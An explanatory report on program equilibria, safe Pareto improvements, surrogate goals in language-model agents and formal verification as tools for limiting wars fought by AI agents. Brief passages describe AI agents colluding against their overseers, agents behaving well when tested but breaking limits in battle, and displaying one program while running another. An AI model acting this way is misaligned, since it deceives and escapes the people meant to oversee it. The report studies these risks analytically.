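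Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that proving no short proof exists may itself take a proof too long for the programs to find. An agent that has given up on the lowest limit may therefore be unable to prove that its opponent has also given up on it, and the two can fail to coordinate as they move to higher limits.

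### The benefit of the doubt

A more trusting program, CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), keeps the limit unless it can prove that its opponent will break it. Critch and colleagues proved that when two copies with long enough searches meet, both break it. Löb's theorem applies here too, but because the programs are searching for proofs of a breach, each proves that the other will break the limit and so breaks it too.

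They left open what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 for a formal system they specify exactly. In that system, DupocBot breaks the limit and CupodBot keeps it, whatever the search length, so DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0 in the limit game.

The proof relies on the fact that "cooperate" and "defect" are two symbols that play exactly the same role in the axioms. Swapping them throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, and swapping them throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. So when the two programs meet, one does the opposite of the other. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, DupocBot must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

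Between programs that can read each other's code, holding fire unless sure the enemy is about to attack, which people tend to consider prudent, does badly against a copy of itself. It does worse against DupocBot, which attacks unless it can prove that its opponent will hold fire. It is safer to hold fire only with a proof that the opponent will do the same. This result applies only to agents that predict each other by formal proof, not to a human commander with an unclear radar picture.

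Duclaux and colleagues also checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the formal version's roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. A skeptical reader needs to trust only ten definitions and an existing library of logic. The team worked through the 78 possible matches, including self-matches, among twelve small programs and settled 69. The other nine depend on an open question about the length of proofs. The team also found that one example in the 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues was wrong. If specialists can mispredict a match between programs a few lines long, a military should be slow to trust its intuition about how two such programs will behave.

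### Seeing only part of the code

Militaries are unlikely to share all their code, so it matters how much of it an agent needs to see. Duclaux and colleagues tested this in simulations of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player scores 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the cooperator scores −1. The players could choose among eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect.

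They began with full access to the code. Some equilibria had full cooperation, some had none, and in one both sides cooperated 11 times in 18. They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot was present in every one. When they added two programs, one designed to cooperate with everyone except DupocBot, the share of populations that ended in full cooperation fell to 97.5 percent.

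With partial access, each program received a set of probabilities for the opponent's identity instead of the opponent's code. The programs most similar to the true opponent, in behavior or in code, had the highest probabilities. Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove, from 0 to 1. A program's caution is how sure it must be, as a probability, that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

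| Caution | Evidence from behavior | Evidence from code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With caution at 0.8 and evidence from behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

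These numbers come from eight toy programs, and it is unclear what a transparency of 0.48 would mean for a drone fleet. They also depend on one of two possible answers to the open question about proof length. Under the other answer, cooperation still wins at high transparency but also appears at some low levels, so there is no single threshold. The link between caution and access seems likely to hold more widely. A state that could not survive a breach would want to be nearly certain, so it would need to see nearly everything. Its opponent would probably be least willing to open its systems in that case. With partial access, DupocBot also loses its guarantee, because a program that acts on probabilities can cooperate with an opponent that defects.

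Duclaux and colleagues were worried about AI agents colluding against the people who oversee them, not looking for ways to encourage cooperation. Their results suggest that letting agents see more of each other would make collusion easier. Levine raises the same risk. In a military setting, two agents that can read each other's code might settle on a limit that neither government chose, such as sparing each other's command systems while the fighting continues elsewhere.

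### Language models that read and write the programs

Language models can read code more loosely than formal proofs require, much as a programmer would. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). They placed models in games where each agent could see the other's full source code, mostly games with small payoff tables like the limit game's, and relied on prompting rather than further training. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) credit them with being first to show that language models can connect the theory of program equilibrium to working agents.

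Lin and colleagues added a way for the programs to improve. A language model reads the opponent's program and writes one that responds to it. The two programs play, and the model receives the payoffs and the results of tests that check whether its code runs properly. It then revises its program while the opponent's stays fixed. Repeating this process solved several standard coordination games and a grid foraging task in which the agents have to coordinate their movements.

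In all of these tasks the agents benefit from working together, so the experiments give little evidence about opponents that want to mislead the agent reading their code. A language model's reading is also a judgment that can be wrong, whereas DupocBot cannot cooperate with a defector as long as its axioms are sound.

Feeding one neural network's weights into another is impractical, which is a major obstacle for weapons. To avoid this, Lin and colleagues had models write their strategies as ordinary code. A military could do something similar by letting a large model plan but routing every strike through a short program that enforces the limit, much like Arkin's ethical governor. The opponent would then need only to read the short program and check that nothing could bypass it.

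Agents can also make commitments without showing their code. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, say that making agents reveal their source code may be impractical. In their games, each agent announces an action, sees what the others have announced, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, they must take the announced actions; otherwise, each chooses freely. They proved that mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, and agents that learned to play this way earned higher rewards than agents trained with several other methods. But the simulated environment enforces these commitments, and two armies would need someone or something else to enforce theirs.

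### From the theorems to a war

The theorems also leave out much of what makes a limit hard to keep. A proof can show that a program will output "level 3", but the actual damage also depends on sensors, aim and whether the program controls all of its side's weapons. In the theorems, the players submit their programs once, for a single decision, while a war may last years and both sides will want to update their software. Each update would require a new exchange of code, and whichever side updated last could exploit having read the other's program first.

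The most demanding assumption is that the code an agent reads is the code its opponent runs. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always swap in a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only outcomes that can be equilibria in pure strategies are those of the original game. In the first version of the limit game, that means both sides break the limit, as if neither had shown any code. A military that displays one program and installs another is making such a swap. One proposed defense is attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from hardware that it is running a particular program.

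Testing a copy of the program has the same weakness. If the opponent's agent can tell a staged provocation from a real one, it can pass every test and still break the limit in battle. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to evaluation awareness, the concern that AI systems behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

### Which limits can hold

Even if both sides could read each other's code perfectly, the theory would allow far too many limits. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, which Cooper and colleagues restate. It says that programs can sustain a given set of average payoffs in equilibrium exactly when the payoffs are feasible and each player gets at least its minimax payoff. Payoffs are feasible if the players could produce them by some choice of actions, possibly random ones. A player's minimax payoff is the best it can secure when the others do their worst to it.

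The minimax payoff in the limit game is 1, because B hurts A most by breaking the limit, and A's best reply is to break it too. Mutual restraint gives each side 3, but a very lopsided arrangement can also give both sides more than 1. If B always keeps the limit while A breaks it 60 percent of the time, A averages 4.2 and B averages 1.2. Each side can enforce this arrangement by submitting a program that plays its part if the other's program is the expected one and otherwise always breaks the limit. B would then get at most 1 by submitting a fairer program, so it does better to accept a limit that A breaks most of the time.

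An agent's minimax payoff, the least that programs can hold it to, falls as weapons become more destructive. If A could inflict a loss of 100 on B whatever B did, B's minimax payoff would be −100 or lower, and programs could hold B to almost any terms, including surrender. In a program game, no agent can reconsider after the programs are submitted. This makes threats credible as well as promises of restraint, so A could extort B even if carrying out the threat would not benefit A.

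The theorem also relies on programs like CliqueBot, which need the other program's code to match their own exactly. Cooper and colleagues proved that programs that simulate each other cannot sustain all the same payoffs unless they share a source of random numbers. With a shared source, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff.

The folk theorem doesn't determine which of these equilibria two agents will reach. If the players prefer different equilibria and each submits a program for its own favorite, they may get the war that both were trying to limit, as the two GRADED programs did. Private information makes this worse, because an agent that hides its strength also hides how bad a deal it would accept. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves no player worse off, whatever the original outcome would have been.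 Such a change may let the two sides reduce the damage without first agreeing on which limit is fair.

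## Making war less harmful without changing who gets what

Two sides that cannot agree on a fair limit might still agree on a less destructive way to settle the same dispute. They would make the same demands and be just as stubborn, but if neither gave way, the clash would do them less harm than a real war. Each side would still back down or win the territory in the same cases as before. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows when such an agreement, called a safe Pareto improvement, is possible. Neither side has to estimate the chance of war first. A safe Pareto improvement is the closest thing in game theory to an agreed limited war, but no two armies are known to have tried one with software.

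### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, geologists find oil in a desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country lets a commission decide what to do, trusting it to bargain better than parliament would. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can raise an army or send only the country's leader. If it raises an army but refrains, the army stays home and guards the border. If only one country has an army, it can invade the other. Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

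| | B demands, armed | B refrains, armed | B demands, unarmed | B refrains, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A demands, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A refrains, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A demands, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **A refrains, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army than without one, whatever the other does, so both arm and only the four outcomes at the top left matter. The game has two equilibria in which neither side chooses at random. In one, Aliceland demands the desert and Bobbesia gives it up, and in the other the roles are reversed. If each commission holds out for the equilibrium it prefers, the result is war, which is worth −3 to each country.

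Matching programs like CliqueBot would not settle this, because the programs would have to specify who gets the desert, which is what the countries disagree about. Oesterheld and Conitzer have the parliaments change the commissions' instructions instead. Each parliament tells its commission to choose only between the two unarmed actions, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as though it were worth −3. The commissions then play this game:

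| | B demands | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **A refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the armed part of the first table, so the commissions should bargain just as they would have. If Aliceland would have got the desert, it still does. If the two countries would have gone to war, two leaders now arrive with rival claims and no troops. The commissions count that outcome as −3, but its actual value to each country is 1.

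If each side demands the desert one time in four, which is the game's only equilibrium in which both sides follow the same strategy, war breaks out one time in sixteen and each country averages a payoff of 0.75. Under the new instructions they clash just as often, but each averages 1. The change leaves neither country worse off whatever the odds are, so they do not need to know them.

Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed alone, Bobbesia's army could invade and Aliceland would get −5. Each parliament also has to see the other's instruction and trust that it is binding. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying the commissioners according to the second table, so that they lose money when the leaders clash. They also show that programs that read each other's code can implement the arrangement as a program equilibrium.

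If the countries disarmed and acted on their true payoffs instead of the pretended ones, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did. Both would therefore demand it, and each would get 1. A country that expected to get the desert and a payoff of 2 would refuse to disarm on those terms. The pretended cost keeps each side's bargaining position as it was.

### Two assumptions about the commissions

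Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. Otherwise, a commission might leave its country unarmed by default, perhaps out of idealism. Its opponent could then expect 5 and would lose by agreeing to the new game, which never gives more than 2. The argument also assumes that removing strictly dominated actions from the game doesn't change how the commissions play.

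They also assume that the commissions play isomorphic games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Without this assumption, the commissions might be bolder when they know a clash is harmless, or might settle on a different winner. If Aliceland would have got the desert in the armed game but Bobbesia gets it in the unarmed one, Aliceland's payoff falls from 2 to 0.

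Without this second assumption, Sauerberg and Oesterheld can prove a change safe only if every possible outcome of the new game is at least as good for both players as every possible outcome of the old one. The prisoner's dilemma version of the limit game meets this condition, because disarmament by both sides raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3. The Demand Game cannot meet it, because no outcome in the table gives both countries at least 2, which is needed to match both (2, 0) and (0, 2). So in disputes about who gets what, the usual reason for a war, the case for safety depends on agents treating a substitute conflict exactly like the real one.

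### Promises an opponent can check afterwards

Bobbesia can count Aliceland's tanks more easily than it can tell whether Aliceland's commissioners really fear a harmless clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore look for safe improvements that need only ex post verifiable commitments, which each side can check by observing the other's actions.

Disarmament is the simplest approach. The players still play for their real payoffs, so disarmament often changes the bargaining as well as the damage, as the desert example shows. Good disarmament deals can also be hard to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game allows a safe one is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large game.

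They also propose token games, which the players play on paper. Their example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each country can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and it can send its navy or make an announcement. A country that claims the whole seaway while the other claims only the disputed part provokes an international outcry and gets a payoff of −10, so by default both claim only the disputed part. They can still each choose to send their navies, and if both do, they fight.

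In the token game, each country writes "navy" or "announce" on a piece of paper, and both turn their papers over at the same time. They have agreed in advance what they will do for each combination.

| What the two choose | Payoffs if they act on it directly | Payoffs in the token game | What they do after the token game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Joint control with probability 0.2, otherwise each has an equal chance of taking the whole seaway |
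| A navy, B announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | A takes the whole seaway with probability 2/3, B with probability 1/3 |
| A announces, B navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | A takes the whole seaway with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/3 |
| Both navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Joint control or war over the disputed part, with equal probability |

Every payoff v in the direct game becomes 0.6v + 2 in the token game. The two games are therefore isomorphic, and each result of the token game is at least as good for both countries as the one it replaces. The extra value comes from an outcome the countries would not reach by themselves, in which one navy controls the whole seaway while the other country only announces a claim to it. This is worth 8 to the first country and −1 to the second, and the lottery shares it between them. A public or cryptographic coin flip lets everyone check that both follow the result. (Sauerberg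 and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last row, but their own rule gives −4, which an even chance of war produces.)

If both countries write "navy", they still fight a real war half the time. The countries themselves play the token game for real stakes, so the worst result has to be worth −4 to each, and no mixture of peaceful outcomes in this dispute is that bad for both.

For a related reason, a token game cannot help with the desert. No lottery over the outcomes in the Demand Game makes one country better off than it is at (2, 0) or (0, 2) without hurting the other, so a safe token game must leave both outcomes unchanged. But a rule mv + b that leaves both 2 and 0 unchanged has m = 1 and b = 0, so it also leaves the war at −3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the same holds for any two-player game with at least two such outcomes among its possible defaults. This is often the case in disputes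 over a fixed prize, because whatever one side gains the other loses.

Their last option would work for the desert. Each country credibly reveals what it would have done by default, and both commit in advance to replace bad combinations of these choices with better ones. For example, if both would have sent armies to seize the desert, they could split it instead. Cabinets would find it hard to prove what they would have done, but an agent already committed to a readable program could show its default choice.

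### Simulated war and renegotiation

A simulated war replaces the fighting with a prediction of its result. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties who accept a lottery in place of a war over territory. The lottery gives each party the same probability of getting the territory as it would have had by fighting. In Fearon's $100 example, fighting is worth $30 to each party, while the lottery is worth $50.

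DiGiovanni and colleagues build this kind of swap into programs that read each other. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which makes the agent's usual demands, and a rule for replacing wasteful outcomes with better ones. When it meets another program, it works as follows:

1. If the other program does not renegotiate, it follows its default.
2. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
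3. It compares the replacement its own rule gives for that outcome with the one the other program's rule gives.
4. If the two replacements match, it does its part in the replacement. If they differ, it acts as its default would.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI agents that dispute how much say each will have over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half. The other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. These demands are incompatible, so by default the device goes off. With renegotiation programs, both agents make the same demands, but when bargaining fails, each proposes a struggle for control without doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, the agents have that struggle instead.

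This is a limited war in the ordinary sense. The two agents still fight and neither has lowered its demands, but they have given up the weapon that would have made fighting pointless for both.

### Surrogate goals

One side can sometimes reduce the harm from threats, without the other's agreement, by giving its agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from things that matter. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the market. Bob could make his agent care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If Bob's agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

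A state might have its agent respond to a threat against an empty hulk as it would to a threat against a crewed ship, if sinking either would cost the enemy the same. The enemy could then press its demands without killing anyone. But if the agent treats the two threats equally, the enemy has no reason to choose the harmless one. DiGiovanni therefore suggests making the harmless threat slightly more attractive by having the agent concede to it as readily as it would to a slightly more expensive threat against the crewed ship.

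Surrogate goals can only deflect threats whose purpose is to hurt. An army that blows up a bridge to stop tanks from crossing would gain nothing by destroying a picture of the bridge instead, even if the defending agent would be equally upset by either. Much of the violence in war has a direct purpose like this, which limits how much of it surrogate goals could replace.

Oesterheld and Conitzer give a different example of a one-sided change. Two robots share a resource, and the second wastes effort guarding it because the first is tempted to steal. The first robot's owner stops it from stealing, but makes it choose which project to work on as though it were still stealing. The second robot no longer needs to guard the resource, and neither owner is worse off.

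### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give surrogate goals to language-model agents. They had GPT-4 draft 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the user, and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumors about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat, which the model should ignore.

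The experiment tested whether a model with the surrogate goal gives in to the burning-money threat as often as the original model gives in to the ordinary one. The team sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario and compared four methods. The first was a prompt that explained surrogate goals. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of the desired responses. In the third, the model decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat and, if so, rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat. It then answered the rewritten version in a fresh copy of the conversation, with no indication that the original threat was harmless. The fourth method was the same as the third but used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

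Fine-tuning matched the original behavior most closely, with the three-step method a close second and the prompt alone much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The team wrote 1,216 more scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, for example in a house fire, to check whether the models now put too much weight on saving banknotes in general. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these scenarios by about 1 to 5 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The prompt changed them by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned step by step before answering, and by more than 10 if it did not.

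In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the team had to add instructions against this before it could test anything else. Some models took "burning money" as a figure of speech for wasting it. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of 101 scenarios. With the plain prompt, Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, scored much worse on standard ability tests, mainly because it refused more questions.

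These models are now several generations old, and newer ones would probably follow the instructions better. The more serious gap is that the experiment had no opponent to convince. A surrogate goal deflects threats only if the threatener believes the agent will respond to the harmless threat as it would to the real one. The experiment also allowed only two responses to a threat, giving in or refusing. A commander under threat could instead counterattack, call on an ally or stall. Oesterheld and colleagues note that having more options makes it much harder to define which response to a harmless threat corresponds to which response to a real one.

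### Cheaper wars, more wars

If clashes become less harmful, each side has a reason to demand more. Suppose that in the unarmed Demand Game, Aliceland's commission secretly ignores its instructions and acts on the real payoffs. It will then demand the desert every time. Bobbesia's commission still counts a clash as −3, so its best reply is to give way, and Aliceland gets 2 while Bobbesia gets 0.

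It can be just as bad if both sides adjust openly. Let a clash in the Demand Game cost each side c, and let q be the probability that each side demands the desert. Demanding is worth 2(1 − q) − cq on average and refraining is worth 1 − q. The two are equal when q = 1/(1 + c), which gives these results:

| Cost of a clash to each side | How often each side demands | How often they clash | Average payoff to each |
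|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 6% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 44% | 0.33 |
| 1, but both bargain as if it were 3 | 25% | 6% | 0.88 |

Making war two thirds less harmful leaves both countries worse off, because they fight four times as often. They gain only if they keep bargaining as if war were as harmful as before. A clash worth 1 to each side, as in the unarmed game, would avoid this problem, but real limited wars still do harm.

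Political scientists call a similar pattern the stability–instability paradox, an idea that goes back to Glenn Snyder's work in the 1960s. If two states have nuclear weapons and each feels sure the other will not use them, a smaller war looks safer to start. The usual example is the Kargil war of 1999, which began after Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir. India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons the year before. Scholars disagree about how much the weapons encouraged the war.

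The same problem arises in Fearon's $100 example. A player that would have settled for a little over $30 to avoid a fight will refuse anything less than $50 if it knows that failing to agree leads to the lottery. The lottery costs nothing here, but if it cost a little, the two sides would pay that cost in disputes they used to settle by talking.

One reply is to let a side benefit from the less harmful conflict only if it has not raised its demands. DiGiovanni describes two versions of this condition. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its opponent takes part in the safe improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as if it had known in advance that the opponent would not take part. An agent could meet the first version but not the second. For example, it might demand 60 percent of the prize from everyone because it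 expects most opponents to take part, when it would have demanded only 50 percent from a particular opponent had it known that opponent would refuse.

An opponent that can read an agent's code can check participation independence by looking at how the agent's demand depends on the opponent's own program. Foreknowledge independence is harder to check because it concerns decisions made before the code existed. DiGiovanni quotes Oesterheld's worry that someone who plans to give an AI system a surrogate goal in 20 years might train it differently in the meantime because of that plan. A state could do the same without intending to cheat. If it expects most of its clashes to be simulated, it has less reason to replace an agent that bargains recklessly, and states that keep reckless agents may win more of their disputes.

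It may help if a developer gives an agent its surrogate goal first and then lets the agent set its own demands, because the agent will mind the harmless threats and will not want to provoke them. If the demands come first, the people who set them will have nothing to lose from a harmless clash. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may therefore work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. That would be difficult for a state whose military doctrine already includes decades of threats.

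### Opponents who refuse

A safe improvement leaves everyone better off if everyone joins, but each side may still lack a reason to join. An agent might fear that being willing to soften a war will make its opponent bolder, much as the warring sides Schelling described worried about offering to talk.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this fear is groundless if the agent is certain that renegotiation "won't be punished", meaning that opponents who do not renegotiate with it will treat it just as they would have treated its original program. The agent can make that program, whatever it is, the default inside a renegotiation program. If the opponent's program does not renegotiate to the same replacement, the agent acts as it would have anyway. If it does, the agent gets something at least as good. The agent therefore loses nothing by renegotiating.

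They consider the assumption mild because an opponent gains nothing by punishing a program that would have treated it the same way anyway, but it seems less mild in a war. DiGiovanni's agenda points out that an agent may base its demands on a crude fact, such as whether the opponent uses safe improvements at all, because an agent that responds to finer details could be easier to exploit. An enemy with a crude rule like "press harder against anyone who offers to limit the war" would violate the assumption.

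The theorem also assumes that both sides choose their programs independently and that each can tell exactly how the other's program would have responded to a different program. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the argument still holds when one side moves first, but says this needs more careful checking. A side that commits first might still lock in a high demand before the other can respond.

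### Choosing among improvements

Two sides that both want a safe improvement may still want different ones. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé and colleagues describe two countries that would otherwise go to war over territory. One might accept only a lottery that matches its chance of winning the war, while the other accepts only even odds. If they cannot agree on a lottery, they fight the original war. Choosing a safe improvement can therefore recreate the bargaining problem it was meant to soften.

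DiGiovanni and colleagues have a partial solution, which Macé and colleagues explain with a game called Costly War. Two countries can split territory worth 100 however they like, but if they make incompatible demands, they fight a war in which each loses 50. Under the solution, each country's program names a set of outcomes it would accept in place of the war, and this set can depend on the other country's program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both countries.

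DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under beliefs like those in the previous theorem, each side does at least as well by accepting outcomes that guarantee both sides a minimum payoff. Each side's minimum is the worst it could do in any outcome that wastes nothing. In Costly War that is 0, the payoff from peacefully giving up the whole territory. So however aggressively the two countries bargain, neither ends up worse off than if it had given up the territory.

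The guarantee stops there because a more generous fallback would give a player a reason to toughen its demands. If Aliceland accepted a fallback worth 10 to Bobbesia, Bobbesia would rather let the talks fail than give up the territory. With a fallback worth 0, Bobbesia gains nothing by holding out instead of giving in. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players with certain beliefs will not guarantee each other anything better.

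The minimum still allows some wars. A fight in which each country spends 50 for an even chance at territory worth 100 is worth exactly 0 to both, the same as surrender, so the theorem would allow it. The theorem rules out any war that would leave either side worse off than surrender, such as a nuclear exchange that destroys both countries. Schelling expected enemies to share roughly this interest in avoiding such wars, and the theorem doesn't require them to agree on what would be fair.

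All of this assumes that each side knows how much the other values each outcome. A state that is unsure may turn down a safe improvement that would benefit it, hoping to look tougher than it is and get a better offer. If disputes recur, refusing could be worthwhile even when it leads to a worse war in the short run.

The definition of a safe Pareto improvement also covers only the players' outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the desert as sparsely populated, but the people who live there are not players in the game. Two states that can fight over someone else's land with little harm to themselves may do so more often, and a safe Pareto improvement for the states could leave the inhabitants worse off.

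### Champions and their armies

People have already used something like safe improvements in war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and "counting coup", in which Plains Indian warriors won honor by touching an enemy and getting away. Both replace some of the killing with a contest that still has a winner.

The biblical story of David and Goliath shows where such arrangements tend to break down. Goliath proposed that the losing side become the other's servants, but when David killed him, the Philistines ran away and the Israelites chased them. The Philistines had lost one man in the duel, and the rest of their army could still run or fight. The loser of a simulated war would likewise still have all its real weapons, and a new reason to use them. A program that accepts the result is therefore of little use unless it controls those weapons.

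## Checking that the inspected system is the one that fights

Suppose A gives B the code that A's drones run and says that reading it is enough for B to trust the river limit. B should agree only if four things are true: the code makes the final decision to strike, the drones in the field run only this code, A has no other means of striking across the river, and someone can prove from the code that the drones will not strike north of the river. Engineers can already write such proofs for suitable programs, but nobody has a reliable way to show that a state is hiding nothing.

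### Proving what a program will never do

A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 seems to rule out the proof. Rice showed that no method can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and only some programs have it. Never ordering a strike north of the river is such a property.

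To see why, suppose B had a perfect checker for the river limit. B could take any harmless program and add a final line that orders a strike north of the river. The new program would break the limit if and only if the original eventually finished. B could then use the checker to determine whether any given program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for all programs.

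B's real task is easier, because it has to judge only the program A gives it. It can also treat that program as unlimited unless someone supplies a proof that it is limited, much as DupocBot breaks the limit unless it finds a proof. A wants to convince B, so it has reason to write code that is easy to prove things about, with few inputs, a fixed amount of memory and no loops that might run forever.

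The best-known program written this way is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what memory and devices other programs can use. Its developers proved in 2009 that the code does what its specification describes. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Boeing later flew an unmanned helicopter with seL4 on board, in a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA gave hackers access to one part of the helicopter's software, and they could not get into the rest from there.

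Such proofs have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude, in a project with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

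Nobody needs to read all 180 million lines. A's own AI can write the proof, and B can check it with software B trusts, such as Lean. B's experts only have to read the statement A has proved and the assumptions behind it.

Inspectors would have to read such proofs closely. The October proofs cover 239 test entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They show that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A program could meet that standard and still send a drone over a river it is not supposed to cross. To prove that it obeys the river limit, someone would have to write the limit as a formula. A careless formula would make the proof worthless if, for instance, it restricted where a bomb lands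 but ignored a blast that reaches the far bank.

The October proofs also apply to compiled code, the machine instructions that a processor executes. If A proved something only about the source code, B would also have to trust the compiler that translates it. Another solution is a compiler with its own proof of correctness. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, one such compiler for the C language, among the first big successes of the method.

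### A small gate around a large model

In an AI weapon, a neural network usually picks the targets, and methods for proving how networks behave lag behind the size of the networks in use. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, while a large language model has millions. Each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their method skips most of these, but they also showed that proving such properties is NP-complete in general.

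Even with unlimited computing power, it would often be unclear what to prove. The collision networks take in distances, angles and speeds, so a rule such as "give no warning if the other plane is far away" is easy to state exactly. But nobody can write a formula that picks out, from all possible camera images, those that show a bus carrying soldiers. Interpretability researchers instead try to work out what a network's parts compute. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that their methods do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

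A military could instead leave the model unproved and route every strike through a short program, as with Arkin's ethical governor. For the river limit, that program might look like this:

```
program GATE(request):
    aim = the coordinates in the request
    if the whole blast area around aim is south of the river
       and the gate's own clock is before the end date
       and the gate's own counter is below the quota:
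        add 1 to the counter
        send aim to the weapon and release it
    else:
        refuse
```

The gate passes on the same coordinates that it checked, so the model cannot get one target approved and strike another. B would want a proof that the weapon never releases unless all three conditions hold, which is quite feasible for a program this short. B would also need to know that the model cannot write to the gate's clock or counter, and that no other wire leads to the release mechanism. A kernel like seL4 can guarantee the first of these in software, but someone has to inspect the wiring.

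Simple gates already exist in consumer satellite navigation receivers, which have to shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide a ballistic missile (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*).

| | Gate around the model | Proof about the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| What B has to examine | A short program, its proof and the wiring | Up to billions of numbers |
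| Limits it can cover | Area, time, number of strikes | Any limit that someone can state exactly |
| If A replaces the model | The proof still holds | A needs a new proof |
| State in 2026 | Engineers could build one with existing methods | Researchers have managed it for small networks |

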